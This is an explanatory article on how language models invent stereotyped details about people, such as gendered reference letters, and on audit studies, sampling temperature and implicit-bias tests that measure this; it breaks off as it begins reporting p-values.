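# Stereotyped fabrication by language models and its effect on decisions

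## What counts as a stereotyped fabrication

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write things about people that neither the user's request nor any known fact supports. These fabrications are stereotyped when they change with a person's apparent race or gender in ways that match a stereotype. A stereotype is a belief that members of a social group share a trait, applied to a person because they belong to that group.

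Reference letters are a simple example. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for separate letters for two imaginary 22-year-old UCLA students, a woman named Kelly and a man named Joseph. The prompts gave no other information about them, so ChatGPT made up the rest. It gave Kelly teamwork and interpersonal skills and called her a "well-liked member of our academic community". It gave Joseph engineering clubs, volunteer work and leadership skills, and called him a "natural leader" and role model. Both letters are flattering. Wan and colleagues chose which paragraph of each letter to print, so the excerpts illustrate a contrast but don't prove it.

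### How a model fills a gap

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, "Emily" can be a single token, while "Emilee" splits into "Emi" and "lee" (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026, *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*). At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then draws one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. After "Kelly's strong", the token for "interpersonal" might be more likely than the one for "mathematical". No step in this process looks up facts about Kelly. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a 2026 guide for life scientists, explains that a model predicts plausible continuations "rather than retrieving verified facts".

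A language model can plan some of its text in advance rather than just drifting from word to word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments in which Claude chose a rhyme before writing the line that led to it. But a model can plan plausible text without checking whether it is true.

Some token always has to come next, whether or not the model has anything to go on. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this produces errors even when every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof turns writing into a yes-or-no test. Take a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors, and count the model as answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above a set threshold. Then:

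error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the yes-or-no test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text. Both corrections are usually small, so a model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones on some subject must also produce false statements about it. Models learn spelling because it has patterns, but birthdays have none, and each person has 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has had only this first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

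Kelly is a more extreme case, since there are no facts about her to learn. The model can draw only on patterns that recur in reference letters and in text around names and descriptions like hers, and the stereotypes come from those patterns.

Developers can train a model to decline to answer when it lacks information, and they partly do. Anthropic found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline by default, and a signal that turns this circuit off when the model recognises a name. The model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines those about "Michael Batkin", a name it has no information on. When the researchers artificially activated the recognition signal, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The signal can also activate by mistake without intervention, when the model recognises a name but has no other information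 about the person.

Most benchmarks, however, reward guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, while a guess might be right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

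The tendency to fill gaps varies a great deal between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, published in July 2026, reports a test of 57 models on 200 made-up names of bacteria, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The models assigned properties to nonexistent species in 0.5% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

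Fabrication is harder to avoid in a letter than in a quiz, because a letter contains no single question to decline. One sample letter in Wan and colleagues' paper recommends Joseph, this time a 60-year-old writer. ChatGPT wrote that the recommender had worked with him for "over 15 years", then left a placeholder for the recommender's name. This is presumably because template letters often have a blank for the signature but rarely for the praise.

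### Errors, and inventions somebody asked for

Computer scientists call most of this "hallucination", and *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds. A factuality hallucination contradicts facts about the world, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts or goes beyond the text the model was given, as when a source places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the model's summary places it in the mountains.

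Factual error and unfaithfulness to a source can occur separately. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary stating that "water is odorless" would be true but unfaithful to that passage. Some earlier work used the source text as the standard of fact, which makes the two ideas the same, as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes. The distinction is now common, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps it, with "factual fabrication" as a subtype for claims that no credible source can confirm or refute.

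Kelly's letter fits neither heading well. Kelly is not a real person whom the letter could misdescribe, and the prompt gave so little information that almost any letter would go beyond it. The user's intent matters more. A short story or a sample résumé is a requested invention, because the user asked the model to make things up. Anything the model adds to a summary of a medical record or a transcript of an interview is an unrequested invention, because the user wants only what is in the source.

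A detail the model invents without being asked is a mistake whatever group the person belongs to, while one the user requested can be faulted only as part of a stereotyped pattern. Reference letters could involve either kind, because the same bare prompt might come from someone who wants a template or from a professor with a real student called Kelly. Wan and colleagues therefore ran two experiments. In one they used bare prompts like those above. In the other they gave the model a biography and counted every sentence the biography did not support as hallucinated.

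### Why one letter proves nothing

Nobody can tell from Kelly's letter alone that "well-liked" is a stereotype. Plenty of students are well liked, of both sexes, and the next run of the same prompt might have made Kelly a natural leader. Outputs do vary this much. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. (It is in the autumn.)

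A stereotype can be detected by comparing many letters. Suppose a model praises teamwork in 60 of 100 letters for Kelly and in 40 of 100 for Joseph. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide less than one time in a hundred. With ten letters each, six against four, chance would do so about half the time. Even the larger sample doesn't show which letters were affected by the name. Around 40 of Kelly's 60 would presumably have praised teamwork under Joseph's name as well, and nothing in the wording distinguishes the other 20. Because the stereotype is a difference in rates, it is hard to prove in a complaint about a single document. The evidence is in all the documents the model would have written for other people.

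Social scientists already had a method for this kind of problem. In an audit study, they change only a signal of identity, usually a name, and compare the outcomes. In the first audits, in the mid-twentieth century, researchers sent actors to apply for jobs. Later, they sent applications by post and then online. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

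The version for language models keeps the prompt fixed, changes the name, repeats each request many times and compares the outputs. In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write ten résumés for each of 32 names, four for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, plus two anonymous versions for comparison. Repeating each request helps account for randomness in the output. Several names per group are needed because models are sensitive to small changes of wording, so even a switch from Kelly to Karen might change the result. The bare-prompt experiment by Wan and colleagues is weaker in this respect because it generated its 120 letters by combining five ages and twelve occupations with only one name for each gender. Its prompts also stated the gender, so it is best read as a test of name and stated gender together.

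Bertrand and Mullainathan's older audit counted callbacks, which are decisions. An audit of generated text compares descriptions, so researchers first have to settle what counts as a leadership word or a foreign qualification. Armstrong and colleagues coded their résumés by hand, while Wan and colleagues used word lists and automatic classifiers.

### What a name carries

Swapping a name to change the perceived race or gender can also change the perceived social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, surveyed 11,530 people about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents rated people with White and Asian names highest on education, income and class, people with Black names lower, and people with Hispanic names lowest. Stating the person's degree did not remove the gap in perceived class between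 Black and White names, although an Ivy League degree made it much smaller. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names in their 2004 study, so class may not explain that result, but it is hard to rule out in general.

The choice of names matters within a group too. Gaddis (2017) reports in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* that people are less likely to read Jalen and Nia as Black names than DaShawn and Tanisha, and that Jalen and Nia are more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that names also signal age, religion and, in South India, caste, and that these signals vary by country. Andrea, for example, is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany.

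For résumés, the most troublesome extra signal is migration. In surveys reported in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023), respondents judged people with Hispanic names roughly 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with White names. If a model then gives a Hispanic-named applicant a foreign degree, the trigger could be ethnicity or its association with immigration. The distinction matters little to the applicant, but it matters to a researcher who wants to name the stereotype. Armstrong and colleagues therefore used a pre-tested list to choose names that people were unlikely to read as immigrants' and about equally likely to read as working or middle class.

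These surveys measure how people perceive names. Models may process names differently, and they certainly do in splitting them into tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei checked about 7,500 fairly common first names against the vocabularies of 12 tokenizers. They found that 47.2% of the White-associated names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of the Black-associated names. A difference remained after they controlled for the names' frequency and length. So two names that people perceive similarly can still be tokenized differently, which might explain part of any gap in the output. Tokenization is unlikely to explain all of it, since *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) reports that models' unequal treatment of names from different groups persists strongly among names with the same number of tokens.

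Name-based audits are also limited because many people's names do not indicate their race. Black and White parents in the United States often choose the same names. Gautam and colleagues cite figures showing that software that guesses race from names is wrong 55–75% of the time for people who identify as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African. The results of an audit that uses distinctive names therefore apply mostly to people with such names. Someone called Alex Johnson may not be affected at all unless the prompt reveals more about them.

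### From a missing fact to a decision

Stereotyped text can cause representational harm, which comes from how a group is portrayed, and allocational harm, which occurs when a group gets fewer jobs, services or other goods. A thousand letters that describe women as pleasant and men as leaders would cause representational harm even if no employer read them. Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, argue that such portrayals matter in their own right because they help keep existing hierarchies in place, and that developers have neglected them. The safety training they reviewed focused on hate, crime and unqualified advice, and the standard evaluation suites they examined did not cover stereotyping.

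Allocational harm requires a longer series of events. The model invents a detail to replace a missing fact, the detail goes into a document, and an assessor who reads it makes a different decision because of it. Suppose the busy professor does have a student called Kelly. The professor types the bare prompt, ChatGPT writes about teamwork, and the professor signs. An admissions committee then compares this letter with one about a natural leader and ranks Kelly lower. Any of these steps can fail to happen. The professor may rewrite the paragraph, or the committee may skim the letters and go by grades. But an invented detail may also affect the decision more often than one would expect, particularly when nobody asked for the invention. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's record has no warning that a detail is made up, whereas a professor who requests a letter without supplying any facts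 at least knows that the contents are invented.

Each link needs different evidence. Audits of generated text cover the invented detail and the document. Studying the assessor and the decision requires giving the documents to people, or to the software that increasingly does the first round of screening, and seeing whether their choices change. Wan and colleagues did not do this. They base their warning that biased letters could lower women's chances of success on earlier research into letters written by people.

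## Why invented details follow stereotypes

ChatGPT made something up about Kelly because it was missing a fact. It gave her interpersonal skills, and gave Joseph engineering clubs, mostly because models learn from human writing which words tend to appear around which names. The software that picks each word can then turn a slight association into a strong one, and safety training removes less of the association than standard bias tests suggest.

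### Associations learned from text

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, so it has to learn which words tend to occur together. It stores part of this knowledge as embeddings, lists of numbers that place each word in a space where related words are close together. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, explain that these positions also capture stereotypes. If "caring" appears near "woman" more often than near "man" in the text, "woman" ends up closer to "caring" than "man" does. This can happen even if every sentence in the text is true and free of prejudice.

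A stereotype can affect what a description is about even when it doesn't make the description less favourable. Nicolas and Caliskan found that GPT-3.5's associations with men and with women did not differ significantly in how warm they were, but a larger share of the associations with women were about warmth. That fits the contrast between Kelly's letter and Joseph's.

Surnames showed a similar pattern. The model's associations did not make people with Hispanic surnames sound significantly more or less competent than people with White surnames, but competence came up less often for the Hispanic surnames. Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that ideas about foreignness may take its place. They didn't measure this directly, but it would help explain how a model could give an applicant with a Hispanic name a foreign degree without writing anything unfavourable.

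These associations seem to carry over into longer texts. Nicolas and Caliskan (2025), in *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, asked four models, including ChatGPT 4.5, which characteristics they associated with 87 social categories. The answers predicted what the models wrote in stories about members of those categories. The characteristics covered 14 subjects, including family, health, geography and status, so an audit that checks only for warmth and competence would miss many of them.

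### How sampling widens a gap

Suppose the next phrase of a letter will praise either teamwork or leadership, and the model gives teamwork a probability of 60% in Kelly's letter and 40% in Joseph's. What the software does with those probabilities depends on a setting called temperature, or T. At a temperature of 1 it uses them as they are. At lower temperatures it favours the likelier option more strongly, according to this formula:

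adjusted probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so Kelly's 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives about 69% and 31%. The gap between the two students widens as the temperature falls:

| Temperature | Teamwork for Kelly | Teamwork for Joseph | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 0.7 | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
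| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

So a model that has learned a modest difference can write as if the difference were absolute. This example is simplified to one choice between two options. A real letter involves hundreds of choices from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and each choice affects the later ones. If the first paragraph praises Kelly's teamwork, the second will probably build on it.

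Low temperature can also hide a stereotype. If teamwork had a probability of 60% for Kelly and 55% for Joseph, the gap would grow from 5 points to 9 at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature near zero, the gap would vanish because the model would always choose teamwork for both students. An auditor who tests a model at only one temperature could therefore overstate or miss a difference that appears in ordinary use.

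### Stereotypes that override the text

A stereotype might matter less when the text supplies the answer, which it did not in Kelly's case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, using more than 11,000 short scenes followed by multiple-choice questions.

In one scene, two neighbours and a friend with a guitar receive bad news. One neighbour has to calm the other, who is close to breaking the coffee table. The question is who reacted violently, and the text settles it. Zhang and colleagues wrote such scenes in three versions:

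- In the anti-stereotype version, the facts contradict a stereotype. The neighbour with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) does the calming, and the neighbour with wavy hair becomes violent.
- In the pro-stereotype version, the facts match the stereotype.
- In the non-stereotype version, both neighbours have the same attribute, so the stereotype can't favour either of them.

Each change of version is an intervention in the sense used in causal statistics. As in an audit study, the researchers set the attributes and kept the rest of the scene the same, so the length of the text or the position of the answer can't explain a difference in errors.

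All seven models made the most errors when the text contradicted a stereotype and the fewest when it matched one. Error rates varied a lot between models. GPT-4o-mini stayed below 6% in every version, while the small model Llama-3.2 exceeded 20%.

To check that these differences were not due to chance, Zhang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two versions of the same scene. It ignores scenes where the model is right both times or wrong both times. If b is the number of scenes the model gets wrong only in one version, and c the number it gets wrong only in the other, the test computes:

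(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Suppose a model errs on 90 scenes only when they contradict the stereotype and on 50 only when they match it. The result is (90 − 50)² ÷ (90 + 50), or about 11.4. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on five kinds of stereotype and compared three pairs of versions, for a total of 105 comparisons. They report that 85 were significant, when about five would be expected by chance. Versions that contradicted a stereotype produced more errors than neutral versions in 34 of 35 comparisons, and more than matching versions in 32 of 35. Matching a stereotype reduced errors less reliably. Only 19 of the 35 comparisons with the neutral version were significant, and a couple of the differences were in the opposite direction.

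GPT-4o-mini's results on gender show why the neutral version needs care. The model made more errors when a scene contained both a man and a woman, but it made no more errors when the facts contradicted the stereotype than when they matched it. The mix of genders, rather than the stereotype, seems to have caused the extra errors.

The model made two kinds of error. Sometimes it chose a bystander, such as the friend with the guitar. At other times it chose the person whose attribute contrasted with the correct person's, such as the neighbour with PTSD instead of the one with wavy hair. Zhang and colleagues call this second kind an "unfairness hallucination", and the stereotypes significantly affected only this kind.

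Models also assigned higher probabilities to unfairness hallucinations than to the bystander errors, and these probabilities were almost as high as those of correct answers. Each answer's probability was measured as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. Software that detects hallucinations by flagging improbable text would therefore tend to miss them. Stereotypes may not be the whole reason for these high probabilities, because the other neighbour is a more plausible culprit than a bystander regardless of stereotypes.

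The models in this experiment chose among four options, so the results don't show how often a model summarising a patient's notes would make the equivalent mistake. The scenes covered age, gender, disability, religion and socioeconomic status but not race. Five of the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. Newer models probably make fewer such errors overall, but their errors could still follow stereotypes, since in this study a lower error rate did not reliably go with a less significant effect.

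### Differences that match no real group

The stereotypes in these scenes already existed in society. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) used four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art to study what happens with material about which no stereotype exists.

Three hundred people looked at some of the images and gave first-order answers, listing three objects, three concepts and one feeling that came to mind. Other people, 300 for each of five pairs of groups, gave second-order answers by predicting what members of each group would list. GPT-4o mini and a small version of Llama 3.2 did both tasks. For the first-order task, each model was prompted to answer as a member of a group, for example a Republican.

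The researchers then gave each list of words to a model and had it guess which of the two groups the list came from or described. An accuracy of 50% is no better than a coin toss. With GPT-4o mini as the guesser, the accuracies were:

| Groups | People's own answers | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini's answers in role | GPT-4o mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49% | 65% | 51% | 90% |
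| Men and women | 54% | 75% | 51% | 85% |
| Introverts and extroverts | 60% | 77% | 77% | 100% |
| City and country people | 51% | 75% | 56% | 95% |
| Morning and night people | 52% | 78% | 65% | 97% |

Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in the inkblots. People who predicted their answers expected some difference, while GPT-4o mini predicted answers so different that a reader could nearly always tell the parties apart.

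Zhao and colleagues describe the human pattern as exaggeration, because people's predictions stayed fairly close in meaning to what people actually saw. The models' predictions moved to different subjects, in directions unrelated to their own first-order answers. The researchers call this "stereotype hallucination", meaning that the model predicts a difference between groups that matches no real one. Presumably the models used words they associate with Republicans or night owls in general, whatever the image.

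Some features of the design complicate the result in the table. The second-order survey falsely told both people and models that research had found significant differences between the groups. A model that follows its prompt closely would tend to produce such differences, but people who read the same statement produced much smaller ones. The guesser is also a language model and presumably shares the stereotypes of the model it judges, which makes that model's predictions easy to sort. With Llama as the guesser, accuracy on GPT-4o mini's predictions for men and women fell from 85% to 71%. The guesser could also miss a real difference between men and women that matched no stereotype.

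Zhao and colleagues put a participant's answers to three images into GPT-4o mini's prompt and asked for that person's answer to a fourth. In the paper's abstract, they describe this as fine-tuning, which means further training, and report that the models went on hallucinating stereotypes afterward. But prompting doesn't change the model, and the experiment involved only first-order answers. The model's answers varied less than people's did, but they differed little between groups. So the test shows that individual examples don't restore human variety. It is still unknown whether real fine-tuning would stop a model from inventing group differences, or whether larger models invent them to the same degree.

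Models can also develop a prejudice about groups that don't exist. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models play a hiring game with made-up ethnic groups, named the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki (Yildirim, 2026, *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*). Every candidate was equally likely to succeed in every job, but the models still sorted the groups into different jobs. They did so more unequally than human players had, and the inequality was greater with newer and larger models.

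The likely mechanism is trial and error. If the first Tufa doctor fails, a player who wants good results tries someone else and never finds out that the failure was bad luck. This mechanism requires feedback from earlier choices, which a model writing a single letter doesn't have, so it matters more for a model that keeps a record of past decisions.

### What safety training leaves in place

After the first stage of training, developers adjust a model so that it avoids offensive answers. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones people preferred. This works well against open prejudice. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 correctly answered that there was not enough information for 98% of the ambiguous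 questions from a standard bias benchmark.

Bai and colleagues then gave eight models a less obvious test. They borrowed the idea from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and faces at speed and psychologists time them. In the version for language models, the prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and has the model write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is:

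bias = (share of Julia's words that are about family) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

If Julia gets five family words and two work words, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. An even split scores 0 and a complete stereotype scores 1. In one test with the words "black" and "white", GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

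On average, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, most strongly on race. The two exceptions were the tests of Hispanic and Asian names, which measured whether models associated the names with positive or negative words. A model could show no bias on these tests and still associate a Hispanic name with a foreign university, because a foreign university is neither positive nor negative.

The larger models tended to show more bias, and two of the smallest, Llama2Chat-7B and Alpaca-7B, showed the least. Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may erase associations from small models while larger ones retain them, but they had no direct evidence of the mechanism. Alternatively, larger models may be better at recognizing that the list contains two kinds of words and sorting them consistently. Changing GPT-4's temperature made no difference, as one would expect if the associations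 were already close to all or nothing, because a 95% preference can only rise to 99.7% at a temperature of 0.5.

Safety training seems to miss these associations because the task doesn't look offensive. The models never refused the word test, but they refused about a fifth of a related set of decision questions, mostly those about guilt and weapons. The same problem probably arises with reference letters, because someone rating a single pleasant letter for Kelly has no reason to mark it down.

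However, a forced choice between Julia and Ben may bring out associations that a letter about one person would not. Bai and colleagues found some sign of this in the decision questions. GPT-4 readily chose Ben to lead the workshop on management and Julia to lead the one on weddings, but it was less biased when it answered yes or no about one candidate at a time. Word-test scores did predict the choices between two people. But Bai and colleagues put both tasks in one prompt and designed the choices to resemble the word test, so GPT-4 may partly have been staying consistent with its previous answer.

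Newer models still show stereotyped associations on the word test. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (November 2026) reports results for seven models on a version about Straattaal, a Dutch street language with many words from migrant languages. All seven linked it to names that suggest a migration background. The link was weakest in Qwen3-30B and strongest in newer and larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Stating the ethnic categories openly in the prompt increased the bias, which is surprising if safety training teaches models to avoid bias when ethnicity is mentioned openly. Part of the association may be accurate, though, because it concerns who speaks the language.

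Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers disagree about how much this reduces bias. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found bias in all ten models they tested and no significant reduction from step-by-step reasoning. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning selectively reduced bias on Bai and colleagues' test. Reasoning may well help in some cases, but it can't be assumed to solve the problem.

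Researchers can also look for stereotypes in a model's reasoning. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) measures how many tokens a model writes before it answers. The prompt tells the model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the other way round, and then gives it a name such as Steve. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) compares the token count to the time a person takes over a hard question.

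OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, also used more on most of the ten tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, used more tokens on the stereotyped pairings for race and gender.

The models' refusals differed in a similar way. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the instruction contradicted a stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when it followed one. Safety training can evidently shift refusals in either direction. In o3-mini it may even have preserved stereotypes, by making the model reluctant to pair Black names with pleasant words and white names with unpleasant ones. Claude's better result should be read with some caution because Claude often recognised the test, and "IAT" appeared in about 16% of its reasoning. Lee and Lai found that this recognition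 didn't explain the pattern of token counts, so the cause is still unclear.

All five models also used more tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so extra reasoning is not in itself evidence of prejudice. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation, which is that a reasoning model forms a quick guess as soon as it reads a question and reasons at excessive length when later steps conflict with that guess. If so, the token count indicates which answer the model guessed first, which for o3-mini was usually the stereotyped one, but not whether the final answer was biased.

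The comparison with people is also uncertain, because psychologists disagree about what the human test measures. *New study challenges the core assumption* (Dolan, 2026) reports an analysis of 109,000 sessions which suggests that scores depend more on people's conscious efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations. Calling a model "implicitly biased" describes its behaviour on a test and need not imply that it has anything like an unconscious mind.

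### The base-rate objection

Most nurses are women, and people from some groups are more likely to have studied abroad. A model that predicts text well should learn these group frequencies, which statisticians call base rates, so one could argue that the stereotyped details it invents merely reflect the world.

The objection is partly right when a user asks for an invention. If the user wants a story about a nurse, making the nurse a woman doesn't misdescribe a real person. Even then, a model that has learned the correct average may not reproduce it. If 60% of some profession were women, a model that had learned that figure exactly would write about women 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and almost always at a temperature near zero.

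An invented detail about a real person can be false even when the model's average for that person's group is correct. Suppose 20% of applicants in one group have foreign degrees, compared with 5% in another, and a model with no information about where anyone studied assigns foreign degrees at exactly those rates. In the first group, four out of five people assigned a foreign degree don't have one. The model also assigns domestic degrees to some people who have foreign ones. Counting both errors, it is wrong about 32% of the first group and 9.5% of the second, so it misdescribes members of the first group more than three times as often even though its rates are correct for both.

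Some of the differences also don't correspond to any real base rate. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly indistinguishable answers about the inkblots, and the Tufa were no worse at medicine than the Weki. Women in generated résumés are likewise younger than men in the same occupations, a gap that census figures don't support.

If models were simply following base rates, they should also rely on group-linked information more when it is informative and ignore it when it isn't. Wu and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* with four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each prompt described two simulated patients, and the model chose which should have priority. Some data fields varied with a hidden group, and the researchers controlled how well those fields predicted a patient's risk. They gave the models 80 examples to learn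 from.

When the fields predicted nothing, switching a patient's values to those typical of the other group still changed the models' probability of choosing that patient by 21 to 29 percentage points. A simple statistical method that used the same 80 examples correctly ignored the fields. As Wu and Xiao made the fields more informative, the statistical method's reliance on them rose to as much as 23 points, while the models' reliance hardly changed. In the main comparison, which pooled three of the models, their reliance rose by only about 0.05 points for each point it should have risen.

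This result counts against the assumption that a model uses group information only as far as the evidence supports it. But it comes from a ranking task, so it doesn't show that models ignore base rates when they write. Prejudice also wasn't the only cause. Three of the four models relied clearly more on the fields when the values appeared as levels 1 to 4 than when they appeared as arbitrary codes, apparently because they treated a higher number as a greater need.

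## Invented praise in reference letters

Many people now use chatbots to help write recommendation letters. Education Week (2024) reports that about a third of high school teachers have used AI tools for these letters. EdSurge's *Are High School Counselors Encouraging AI for College Applications?* (2025) describes a school counsellor in West Virginia who writes 120 to 150 letters a year and turns to AI when he is stuck or short of time.

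Letter writers usually know something about the student, so the experiment in which Wan and colleagues supplied a biography is more realistic than the bare prompts for Kelly and Joseph. The researchers measured gender bias separately in the sentences that the biography didn't support, and called bias that persists or grows in this invented text "hallucination bias". The experiment is good evidence that models write differently about men and women with the same biography, but much weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that inventing things makes the difference larger.

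### One biography under two names

The biographies came from Wikipedia and covered ten fields, including acting, comedy, dance, sport and writing. Wan and colleagues took two random paragraphs about each person's life and career, then made a male and a female version by inserting a random name of that gender and matching pronouns. This gave 3,014 pairs. As in other audit studies, the two versions in a pair differ only in the signals of identity.

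The automatic swap introduced some errors. One letter praises a "Christoph Walters" for playing Shug Walters in *The Color Purple*. Margaret Avery played the character, a woman named Shug Avery, so the software had evidently replaced "Avery" in both names. Both versions of every biography got new surnames, so such errors should affect men's and women's letters about equally.

The model was prompted to write as a "prestigious" member of the person's profession. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, produced a letter for all 6,028 biographies. Alpaca, a small open model from Stanford University, produced 4,228 usable letters, about 70% of the total. The rest were empty, repetitive or off topic. Dropping them may have left some letters without a counterpart, so Alpaca's results are slightly less reliable.

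Wan and colleagues scored the letters for formality, positivity and agency, using software that classifies one sentence at a time. Agentic language is about leading and achieving, while communal language is about helping and getting along with people. For example, "a standout in the industry" is agentic and "great to work with" is communal. A letter's agency score is the percentage of its sentences that the software labels agentic, and the other two scores work in the same way. To compare the genders, Wan and colleagues computed:

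t = (men's average − women's average) ÷ √(s²/n for men + s²/n for women)

Here n is the number of letters and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary from letter to letter.

ChatGPT's letters for men scored higher than its letters for women on agency (t = 10.47) and positivity (t = 5.93). Alpaca's letters for men scored higher on agency (t = 8.42) and formality (t = 3.04). Men's letters also scored higher on formality with ChatGPT and on positivity with Alpaca, but these differences were significant only at the paper's lenient 10% threshold.

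A t of 10.47 leaves practically no chance that the gap is a fluke, but the gap need not be large, because t also grows with the number of letters. With 3,014 letters for each gender, this t corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's letter would be more agentic than a randomly chosen woman's about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if gender made no difference.

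The adjectives, too, only partly matched gender stereotypes. "Warm" and "emotional" were among those most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women, but "kind", "generous" and "humble" were among those most typical of its letters for men.

### What counted as invented

To find the invented sentences, Wan and colleagues used an entailment model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They gave it the whole biography and one sentence of the letter at a time, and counted each sentence that didn't follow from the biography as hallucinated.

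Suppose a comedian's biography lists an award she won in 2010. It follows that she is an award-winning comedian, but not that she has toured Europe or is a joy to work with.

This method can process thousands of letters without outside knowledge of whether a sentence is true. It suits summaries, but reference letters are meant to give opinions, and a list of someone's jobs and awards can't entail those. The paper prints some of the sentences that the software marked, including one that praises a woman's "infectious personality and positive attitude" and a counterpart that praises a man's "natural comedic talent, professionalism, and dedication". The contrast is stereotyped, but neither sentence contains a false fact that a reader could check. Much of the marked text is probably similar filler, or courtesies such as "I highly recommend her".

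Some inventions are more serious than others. In one sample letter, ChatGPT wrote that the recommender had first met an actress when she was 19 and starring in her first major role, which a reader would take as first-hand testimony. The method gives this claim the same label as "I highly recommend her".

The software also labels whole sentences, so a single unsupported adjective can cause a sentence listing genuine awards to be counted as invented. Researchers who want to study only false facts would have to separate invented events from general praise, by hand or with a more precise classifier.

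### Whether invention widened the gap

Wan and colleagues compared the invented sentences with the full letters, separately for each gender. They used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. For women, they tested whether the invented text was less formal, less positive or less agentic than the full letter. For men, they tested whether it was more so. These were the p-values:

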